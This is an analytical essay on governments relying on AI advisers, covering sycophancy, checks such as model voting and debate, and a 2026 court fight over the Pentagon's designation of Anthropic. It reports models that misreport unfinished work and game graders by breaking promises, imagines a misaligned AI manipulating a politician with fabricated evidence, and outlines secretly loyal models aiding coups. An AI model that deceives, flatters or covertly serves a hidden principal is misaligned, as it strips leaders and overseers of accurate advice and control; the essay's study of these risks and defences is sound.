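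An adviser with a long record of good forecasts could make the problem worse, because officials could stop checking its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

People are often right to trust a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the controls during an F/A-18's catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer handles the launch better than they do. She argues that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security unless training and procedures help that person use it well. The Navy can use the results of each launch to learn when pilots should leave the computer alone, but a government rarely gets such clear feedback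 on strategic advice.

All these aircraft experiments measured errors of commission. Nobody had to notice that something was missing, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people would notice what a selective briefing leaves out.

### Training that rewards approval

Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based largely on Carl Shulman's ideas, warns that this tends to produce systems that tell users what they want to hear, even if nobody set out to build a persuasive AI. It also describes how a user who finds an assistant right about everyday matters could start to rely on it where they can't check, and eventually let it filter their news.

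Suppose officials approve 90% of the briefings that agree with them and 50% of those that don't. When the officials are wrong, an adviser that agrees with them anyway will earn more approval than an honest one, unless the officials discover the flattery and withdraw their approval more than 44% of the time. They might do so that often for a summary of a trade report, but almost certainly not for advice about what a rival will do in three years.

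Models can also learn to serve whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In such a run, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader will behave identically to one that does what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and used invented documents to train one to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other to believe the reverse.

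Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. In an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought the grader wanted.

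OpenAI never released these versions, and safety training may reduce the tendency to please graders. But Højmark and colleagues expect it to grow, because companies are using more of the training that produces it and pleasing the grader is rewarded in many tasks. Safety tests may also miss it, since a model that has learned to please graders will try to please safety testers. An AI adviser may treat the officials who rate its briefings as its graders. If they reward candour, it will be candid, at least while it expects them to read and rate its work.

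The results can look much like the misleading briefing. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience of long, difficult tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since replaced by newer models. Without clearly lying, the models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. A report would list everything the model had done and either leave out the part it had skipped or mention it in a vague line about limitations. When the researcher asked directly whether the model had completed all its instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't.

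The researcher attributed this to habits that training rewarded rather than to any plan, and thought these particular problems were about 70% likely to be much reduced within a year. He expected similar behaviour to persist on work that is very hard to check and on which experts often disagree. Strategic advice is that kind of work. The models' admissions suggest that a leader could learn a lot by asking what a briefing leaves out. But these models were covering up unfinished work, and a model with a hidden loyalty might admit less.

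### Why leaders are easy to flatter

A head of government is probably more exposed to sycophancy than most people who use AI. Some of the people around her are trying to undermine her on behalf of a rival faction, so she has good reason to suspect disloyalty when someone disagrees with her. An honest AI adviser that contradicts her can look like another saboteur. Her career has also taught her to trust her own judgement, though her success may partly be luck. If 1,024 politicians each fought ten elections decided by coin tosses, about one would win all ten, and would probably credit her own judgement.

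She may still accept unwelcome facts if they are clear enough, such as a photograph of an empty missile silo. She will find it much harder to know how seriously to take an unwelcome judgement about what the rival intends. She is therefore likely to prefer an adviser that agrees with her on these questions, where she most needs a second opinion.

Flattery would also make her overconfident. Suppose she is 60% sure that the outbreak came from a weapons test, and her adviser, which she believes is right 80% of the time, agrees. Her confidence would then rise to 86%. But if the adviser would have agreed whatever the evidence showed, she has learned nothing and should still be 60% sure.

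Politics also rewards loyalty, which can conflict with telling the truth. Suppose the leader accuses the rival, the tests show ordinary flu, and a journalist or a member of parliament asks the adviser whether anyone had warned her about the pipe. If the adviser lies to protect her, other officials learn that it will lie, and she has to wonder whether it also lies to her. If it tells the truth, she may stop confiding in it or replace it with a more discreet one.

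Human officials often escape this conflict by declining to comment. An AI could do the same, but it would have to refuse every question about its private advice, because if it refused only when the answer was embarrassing, each refusal would reveal the answer. This rule would still not settle what the AI should tell a minister, a court or an inquiry with a right to know.

Delivering bad news, especially to a dictator, ought to be easier for an AI than for a minister, because the AI has no career or family to protect. But the officials who maintain it do, and they can change its instructions if its honesty gets them into trouble.

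## When influence over leaders amounts to power

A leader who always follows an AI adviser's recommendations gives it great influence over her country, even if it never misleads her. Whether that influence counts as power depends on how one defines power.

### What counts as power

In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not do. He suggested measuring it by comparing how likely a person is to do something with and without the attempt to influence them. Suppose that, in the outbreak near the laboratory, the head of government would accuse the rival 10% of the time if her AI adviser said nothing and 70% of the time if it recommended doing so. On Dahl's measure, the adviser's power over that decision is 60 percentage points.

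The social theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that this definition was too narrow because it covers only open disagreements. People can also hold power by keeping a question off the agenda, or by shaping what others believe and want so that they never think of objecting. An adviser that omits a call to the rival's health minister from its list of options controls the agenda. One that gradually convinces the leader that her rival respects only force has changed what she wants, and she will mistake its later recommendations for her own views. This influence is hard to measure because nobody knows what she would have wanted without the adviser.

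How often a leader agrees with her AI adviser is a poor measure of the adviser's power. Suppose she follows its recommendation in 98 of 100 decisions but would have made the same choice without it in 90 of those 98. The adviser changed eight decisions. To learn how many it could change, a government would have to see what she does when the advice is bad. In an exercise, she could write down her decision, read a deliberately wrong briefing, and decide again.

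*Latent power* is the ability to change what powerful people do, whether or not anyone is using it. If the leader switched to the wrong choice in 60 of 100 exercises, her adviser would have a lot of latent power, even if every real briefing had been honest.

A leader who habitually follows an AI adviser gives latent power to whoever can change its answers, even if the adviser is honest. A developer can retrain the model, and an operator can change its instructions overnight, while the leader's habit of following it stays the same. A thermometer has no such power over a doctor who always believes it, because it can't choose what to display, and an adviser that could only ever report the truth would be similar.

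### Three cases

A long record of good advice can make one false briefing very powerful. Suppose a leader is 95% sure that a rival's troop movements are only an exercise, and her AI adviser falsely reports a coming attack. If she thinks the adviser is right 80% of the time, her estimate of the chance of attack should rise from 5% to 17%, and she will probably ask for more evidence. If a thousand correct briefings have convinced her that it is right 99.9% of the time, her estimate should rise to 98%. She would be reasoning correctly from what she believes about the adviser, even though the briefing is false.

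A model that serves every ministry could have considerable power even if it rarely changed any one minister's mind. Suppose a cabinet of 21 is voting on a treaty, and each minister is independently as likely to vote for it as against it. The treaty passes half the time. If the model's briefings raise each minister's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, it passes about 83% of the time. Few ministers would notice such a small change in themselves. They might also take each other's agreement as confirmation, even though they had all read versions of the same briefing.

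One model could also advise both sides of a dispute without either having chosen it as a mediator. The United States and China are unlikely to rely on each other's models, but smaller rivals could easily buy from the same company. Suppose each government asks whether the other is about to mobilise, and the model tells both that it is. Each mobilises as a precaution, sees the other do the same and concludes that the forecast was correct, so the model's record improves on both sides. The governments could discover what had happened by comparing their briefings, but rivals rarely do that. The model wouldn't need to plan this, because two separate copies that both overestimated hostility would produce the same result. An accurate model could instead calm both sides, which is one reason some people want AI in these jobs.

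### Rushing's argument

The AI safety researcher Cody Rushing thinks governments could easily come to depend on an AI that is deceiving them. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, Rushing imagines a busy politician whose AI tries to turn him against a longtime adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state later had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI then tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him.

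More evidence arrives over the next month. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report fabricated by AI finds that the adviser's foreign policy ideas have consistently been wrong. Emails from constituents, some of them AI-generated, demand action on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI gives him the weakest counterarguments available.

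According to Rushing, the greater danger of AI persuasion is that trusting the AI will nearly always be in the politician's interest, though people tend to picture a salesman's pitch. The AI earns his trust by being useful, and it filters what he sees because it summarises his documents and decides what he should read first. Officials who distrust their AI work more slowly and lose ground to those who don't. Someone who knows the truth may never reach the politician, or may seem like one voice against many. Rushing points out that tobacco executives long maintained that smoking was safe.

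Rushing doesn't expect an AI to convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, only of claims slightly outside what they would normally accept. Even so, the argument makes pessimistic assumptions:

- The AI outperforms people at every task they can do remotely, and makes AI research a hundred times faster.
- It is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, perhaps because it seeks power or because a foreign state corrupted its training.
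- Developers can't easily train it to stop, and different models may help each other deceive.
- Governments have taken no precautions.

No public model outperforms people at every kind of remote work. But parts of the argument apply to much less capable models, since existing models can earn trust by being useful and choose what to include in a summary.

The tobacco example is less discouraging than it looks. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, a year after the government's first major report on smoking and cancer, and fewer than 12% do now. The executives also had a financial reason to deny the evidence, and a leader misled about a rival wouldn't. However, the correction took decades, and a leader in a crisis may have only hours to decide.

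The claim that cautious officials fall behind probably applies most to ministers, who have to argue in cabinet against colleagues with better briefings. A head of government can often set the timetable and rarely loses office for taking an extra day to consider a treaty.

### Why advisers rarely capture states

Human advisers have enjoyed some of the same advantages for centuries, and few have captured a state. Those who came close often served a ruler with few other sources of information. After the Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in AD 27, the commander of his guard, Sejanus, controlled access to him and used accusations of treason to destroy rivals. Sejanus fell from power in 31. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia had warned Tiberius about him in a letter carried by a trusted slave.

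Modern leaders have many more sources of information than Tiberius had, including ministers who dislike each other, intelligence agencies, foreign governments, journalists and an opposition that looks for mistakes. If an AI told a prime minister that her foreign secretary was disloyal, he would have a chance to reply. This protection weakens if the other sources rely on the same model. Unlike Sejanus, who could control access to one emperor, a single model could summarise the mail of the whole cabinet and of the journalists who report on it.

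Governments have adopted AI unevenly, and US agencies still use it mostly for routine work rather than statecraft. But avoiding AI only partly protects a leader from its influence, because her staff may have used it to write the memos she reads.

### Who holds the power when the adviser obeys

An adviser may have no aims of its own and simply follow instructions. Several people could then use the leader's reliance on it.

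| Who | How they can change the advice | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains each new version and decides what it will refuse to do | Asking the old and new versions the same questions |
| Operator, such as a ministry's technical staff or a contractor | Writes its standing instructions and chooses which files it can read | A record of every change, open to an outside auditor |
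| Leader | Orders changes, or replaces an adviser she dislikes | Officials who object, resign or talk to the press |
| Outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service | Corrupts its training data or the documents it reads | Tests of the model, or sources it has never handled |

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI far more capable than today's to seize a country. In one route, the head of an AI company could order AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until such models served in governments and armies. They would help him fully, perform worse for everyone else, and give his opponents misleading technical and strategic advice.

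An AI adviser's hidden loyalty would be valuable to whoever it served, even if nobody attempted a coup. Suppose a president follows her AI adviser's recommendations on which companies to regulate and which to hire. If the adviser secretly serves the head of one of those companies, that executive holds part of the power of her office. Governments therefore have reason to test for hidden loyalties even in advisers that only write memos, although current tests can't rule them out.

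Forethought is also concerned about AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that leaders who want to seize more power usually need a justification their supporters can rally behind. With capable enough AI, leaders could replace many of those supporters and would have less need to justify themselves.

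In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry helped bring about an impeachment inquiry. An obedient AI would have drafted the order and the legal case for it without protest. Nixon would still have needed an official to sign it, so replacing human advisers with AI removes less of the protection that such refusals provide than replacing the officials who carry out orders.

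Advice from an AI could also help a coup succeed. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military plotters win by convincing officers that the rest of the armed forces already support them. This is why they seize radio stations. If one AI adviser served every headquarters, each commander might ask it what the others were doing. If it told them all that the others had accepted the new leader, they could end up doing so too. Davidson thinks plotters might need only a tenth of the forces if the rest did nothing.

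### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A US court has already considered whether a developer's influence over its model is a security risk. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March he designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

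One of the Pentagon's reasons was that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". Another was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made officials wonder whether the company might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the legal definition depends on the company's actions, not its motives.

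The judges were mainly concerned that Claude might refuse to work. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

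Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage.

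On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree.

The majority came close to treating latent power as a security risk, since its reasoning didn't depend on bad intentions. But every supplier trains new versions of its models, so removing Claude left the Pentagon dependent on other companies with the same latent power. Anthropic differed from them in openly refusing a contract term. An official can see when Claude refuses a task and switch to another tool, although a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. The official may not notice when an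 adviser slants its advice, so the ruling deals with the kind of influence that is easiest to detect.

The dispute also showed how much power a government has over developers, who may drop rules that a leader dislikes to keep their contracts. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a transcript obtained by CNBC and quoted by Techdirt. There is a democratic argument for Altman's position, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But it also gives the adviser's power to whoever holds office and leaves one fewer person able to object.

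### Limits on dependence

Governments could buy from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends for critical systems. In the cabinet example, if three suppliers each served seven of the 21 ministers, one slanted model would raise the treaty's chance of passing from 50% to about 62%, rather than to 83%. Each supplier would still greatly influence the ministers it served, unless those ministers consulted more than one model.

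Competition may not last. Forethought expects rising costs and faster AI research to leave fewer leading developers. Switching systems is also slow. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so a government that wants an alternative in a crisis needs to have one already running.

Rushing recommends that governments avoid large shared memory banks, which would help copies of a model coordinate their stories across offices. Without one, a model that lied to the foreign minister would find it harder to plant supporting evidence at the defence ministry. Copies that had all learned the same hidden loyalty in training could still slant their advice in the same direction, and copies could pass information through the documents that ministries send each other. The government would also lose a useful check, because an adviser that could see across ministries might notice that two of them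 were making contradictory promises to a rival.

With published rules, officials would know what behaviour to expect. A government could require its AI adviser to give the strongest case against each recommendation, list the options it left out, and refuse to help anyone evade a court order. If legislators had access to the same model, they could check whether it kept to the rules. But rules can't settle every case. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal. A leader could also have the rules changed. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon responded by excluding its model. Rules that a legislature wrote into law would be harder to remove.

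Whatever rules it adopts, a ministry needs people who could do the AI adviser's work themselves. If it stopped hiring analysts and a tenth of them left each year, fewer than half would remain after seven years. It could change AI suppliers in months, but training new analysts would take much longer. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, years after dropping them, partly in case an enemy disabled GPS. Governments could similarly keep some analysts in practice by having them write their own assessments before reading the adviser's. This is harder for a small state that never had many specialists and may get its first good advice on a distant rival from AI.

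A government could also switch off its AI adviser for a week every few months without warning the staff. If the ministry couldn't function, ministers would learn how much latent power the adviser had before anyone tried to use that power.

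## Checking strategic advice

A head of government can't tell from a briefing alone why it omits a fact such as a burst pipe at a rival's laboratory. She can check the advice by putting the same question to other AI models, having a second model argue against the adviser's case, or having her own analysts study the evidence separately. How much each check helps depends on whether the checker makes mistakes in different cases from the adviser.

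### Asking several models

The quickest check is to give the 400 intelligence reports to three models from different developers, have each answer alone, and follow the majority. This protects well against a fault in one model, such as a hidden loyalty, a changed instruction or an answer that varies from run to run. To swing the result, someone would have to corrupt two models.

Majority voting works less well against ordinary mistakes. Suppose each of three advisers is wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But advisers often show *correlated error*, meaning they tend to be wrong in the same cases. If half of each adviser's errors occur in cases where all three are wrong together, those cases make up 5% of the total. In the other 95%, each adviser errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which adds a wrong majority in another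 0.8% of all cases. The majority is then wrong in 5.8% of cases, about twice the rate for independent advisers.

| Share of each adviser's errors that all of them make | Wrong majority with three advisers | Wrong majority with nine advisers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| A quarter | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Three-quarters | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Nine independent advisers would rarely be wrong at the same time. But if they share half their errors, a majority vote of nine is barely better than a vote of three, because voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

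Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they had different developers and designs. A government that bought the best model from each of three companies might therefore get advice that was less independent than it expected.

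Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would have happened less than once if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so even a unanimous panel leaves real doubt. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared mistakes may have been defensible readings.

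Voting can even hide the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When two of three answers agree, a leader should therefore read the third before accepting the majority's answer.

Forecasts are closer to strategic advice than legal questions are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. By the formula Kohli uses, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same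 direction when an unlikely event happens. The study also used older models.

Combining different models can still help. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate by itself, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

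The developer's name is a poor guide to which models make different errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another developer's family of models shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking than one from the same family. A ministry would have to compare the candidate models' past answers to questions whose outcomes are now known, and pick accurate models that had made different errors. It would also have to give them the original reports, because if one program had already chosen 400 out of thousands, no model on the panel would see what that program left out.

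Models are also biased judges of their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. The models preferred their own output to better human work. A model that had to choose between an AI briefing and an analyst's memo might therefore choose the briefing even if the memo were better. Removing the authors' names may not prevent this, because models can sometimes recognise their own writing.

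In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule on 378 moves in a simulated crisis, where the questions had no correct answer. When a judge could set the odds of success freely, running it again changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes. When it had to adjust a starting number from a rulebook, a second run changed 3% to 6%. A ministry that uses models as reviewers should therefore give them a written standard, although consistent rulings can still be wrong. Epstein also hoped that a wide spread in four judges' ratings of a move would identify doubtful rulings, but it did not.

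### Setting models against each other

In a vote, nobody has to explain why the other answers are wrong. Debate adds that. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
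4. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to expose the other's mistakes.

Using debate to check advice depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't judge a professional's opening move, but can see who wins if two professionals play the game out. In their small experiment, two programs took turns revealing single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

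In the case of the outbreak near the rival's laboratory, the adviser might argue that cancelled staff leave points to a weapons test. Its opponent cites the report of the burst pipe. The adviser replies that the pipe served the canteen. The opponent then produces the repair order, which lists the location as the room where the laboratory stores its viruses, so the leader has to read only that order instead of 400 reports.

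Debate suits the problem of selective briefing because an opponent has a reason to bring up evidence the adviser leaves out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) points out that a judge who hears only one expert can't tell whether contrary evidence doesn't exist or the expert is hiding it. But an opponent can only bring up evidence it finds. In two-thirds of the paper's debates in which human judges chose the wrong answer, the debater arguing for the correct answer had picked poor quotations.

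Debate has helped human judges in several experiments, but results with AI judges are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people's judgements about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used two-answer questions about unfamiliar science and technology.

| Judges | Right before | Right after |
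|---|---|---|
| People judging COVID-19 claims, after a debate | 63% | 70% |
| People judging science questions, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People judging science questions, after one expert argued one side | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 judging science questions, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging science questions, after a debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model, judging science questions, after a debate | 72% | 48% |

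Carro and colleagues had about half their human judges start with a false belief about the topic, which is why the first score is below 50%. Debate corrected many of them, but 58% is not far above chance. When the researchers combined people's separate verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

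Discussion among AI judges could make their verdicts worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A ministry that lets its models confer should therefore use different ones, and should record each model's answer before the discussion.

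Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. They paired strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections instead of checking them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

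Developers could also use a critic in training, so that an adviser learns fewer of the errors its judges miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the trainers used an answer key. But in early trials the critic learned to win by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words.

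People fall for similar tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. These devices moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The study included only debates in which the device had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

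Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A leader could have two officials read the same debate in opposite orders and see whether their verdicts differ. She could also ask them which document they based their verdict on. In the detective stories, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though this may be because better judges noticed more evidence.

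### Judgement, secrets and deadlines

The judges in these experiments faced questions with known answers, but many questions in a crisis have no known answer. Debaters can settle whether the pipe burst because there is a repair order, but no document shows how the rival's leader would react to an accusation. Debate on that question may end with two plausible stories, and the judge may choose the better-told one. Debate would help the head of government most if it listed the facts both sides now accept and the judgements on which they still differ, without declaring a winner.

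A head of government can see almost anything her agencies hold, so secret evidence is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Irving and colleagues warn that debate works only if debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. An official with access to the original report can check a quotation in a minute, but sources whose identity only a few people know are harder to check. If a report relies on an agent in the rival's health ministry, neither debater can show whether that agent is honest.

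Both debaters also need the same files and similar ability. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) draws a comparison with American criminal courts, where the prosecution usually has more resources than the defence, which distorts verdicts. An adviser that has worked in the leader's office for years would have a similar advantage over a new critic.

The critic must also be trying to win. Two copies of one model with the same hidden loyalty could both leave out the pipe. Rushing, in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, doubts that even rival AIs would always be willing and able to expose each other. Rushing also thinks a leader who watches two AIs contradict each other might side with her favourite, stop trusting both, or dismiss the dispute as a glitch. A government should therefore decide before a crisis how it will respond to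 such a disagreement, for example by searching for the original document.

Debate does best under short deadlines. In Carro and colleagues' format, each side had three turns of at most 100 words, so a leader could read the whole debate in about two and a half minutes. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge has to read in theory. One debater writes out every step of a long calculation, the other points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 binary digits, which is 23 digits for about a million steps.

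A strategic argument has no such chain of exact steps, and the theory assumes that the critic always finds the error if there is one. But the judge should still spend her time on the disputed claim. In practice, most of the delay would come from tracing a document or telephoning someone who was there.

### Human analysts

Analysts can do some things that a panel of models can't, such as calling a doctor in the town. Their mistakes should also differ from a machine's, though perhaps less than one would hope, because models learned from what people wrote. Spiro found that, even before ChatGPT existed, Metaculus forecasters had biases across five subjects that closely matched those of the models. With only five subjects, this is weak evidence.

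Intelligence agencies have long tried to organise disagreement, with uneven results. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let a group of outside experts (Team B) use the same secret material as the agency's analysts (Team A) to challenge their estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. This was worth trying because the CIA had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s.

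The best-known panel of Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions. Its members already believed that the CIA was too complacent, and they reported that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. They expected it to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235. They found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting American submarines, but suggested that one might have been deployed anyway. In 1989 an internal CIA review concluded that the agency itself had overestimated the pace of Soviet modernisation since the mid-1970s, so on that subject Team B had pushed the government towards a larger overestimate.

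A ministry can now create its own Team B in minutes by telling a model to argue that the rival is hostile. The model will produce arguments for this whether or not it is true. A fairer exercise would assign a different model to each explanation of the outbreak and give them all the same files and word limit.

Devil's advocacy gives someone the job of objecting. After the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. Charles Schwenk reviewed experiments on the method in 1990 and found that it led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking than one who was playing the part. Listeners who knew the objection was an act tended to think of more arguments for what they already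 believed. An AI critic told to object may have the same weakness, so a leader should also look for an official who really thinks the leader's plan is a mistake.

The third tradition is the *structured analytic technique*, a fixed procedure that slows analysts down and makes their reasoning visible. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list every explanation they can think of, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and favour the one with the least evidence against it. In the outbreak, cancelled staff leave is consistent with both an accident and a weapons test, so it does little to distinguish them, while flu in two neighbouring towns counts against both.

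One of the few careful tests of this technique was disappointing. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in it with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at recognising which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging several analysts' answers, helped much more, reducing the average error by 61%.

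That result favours asking several people separately and combining their answers, and a government can include an AI's answer too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a rule of this kind, partly on geopolitical forecasts. A human and an AI answer separately. The decision-maker accepts their answer if they agree, and otherwise a second human decides. If all three are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the rule is right 89.6% of the time. A majority vote of three such people is equally accurate, but the rule needs only 1.3 human judgements on average. If the human reads the AI's answer first, the errors stop being independent and most of the gain disappears.

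### Looking inside the adviser

Besides checking the advice itself, a government could try to examine the reasoning behind it, but this is becoming harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The Institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

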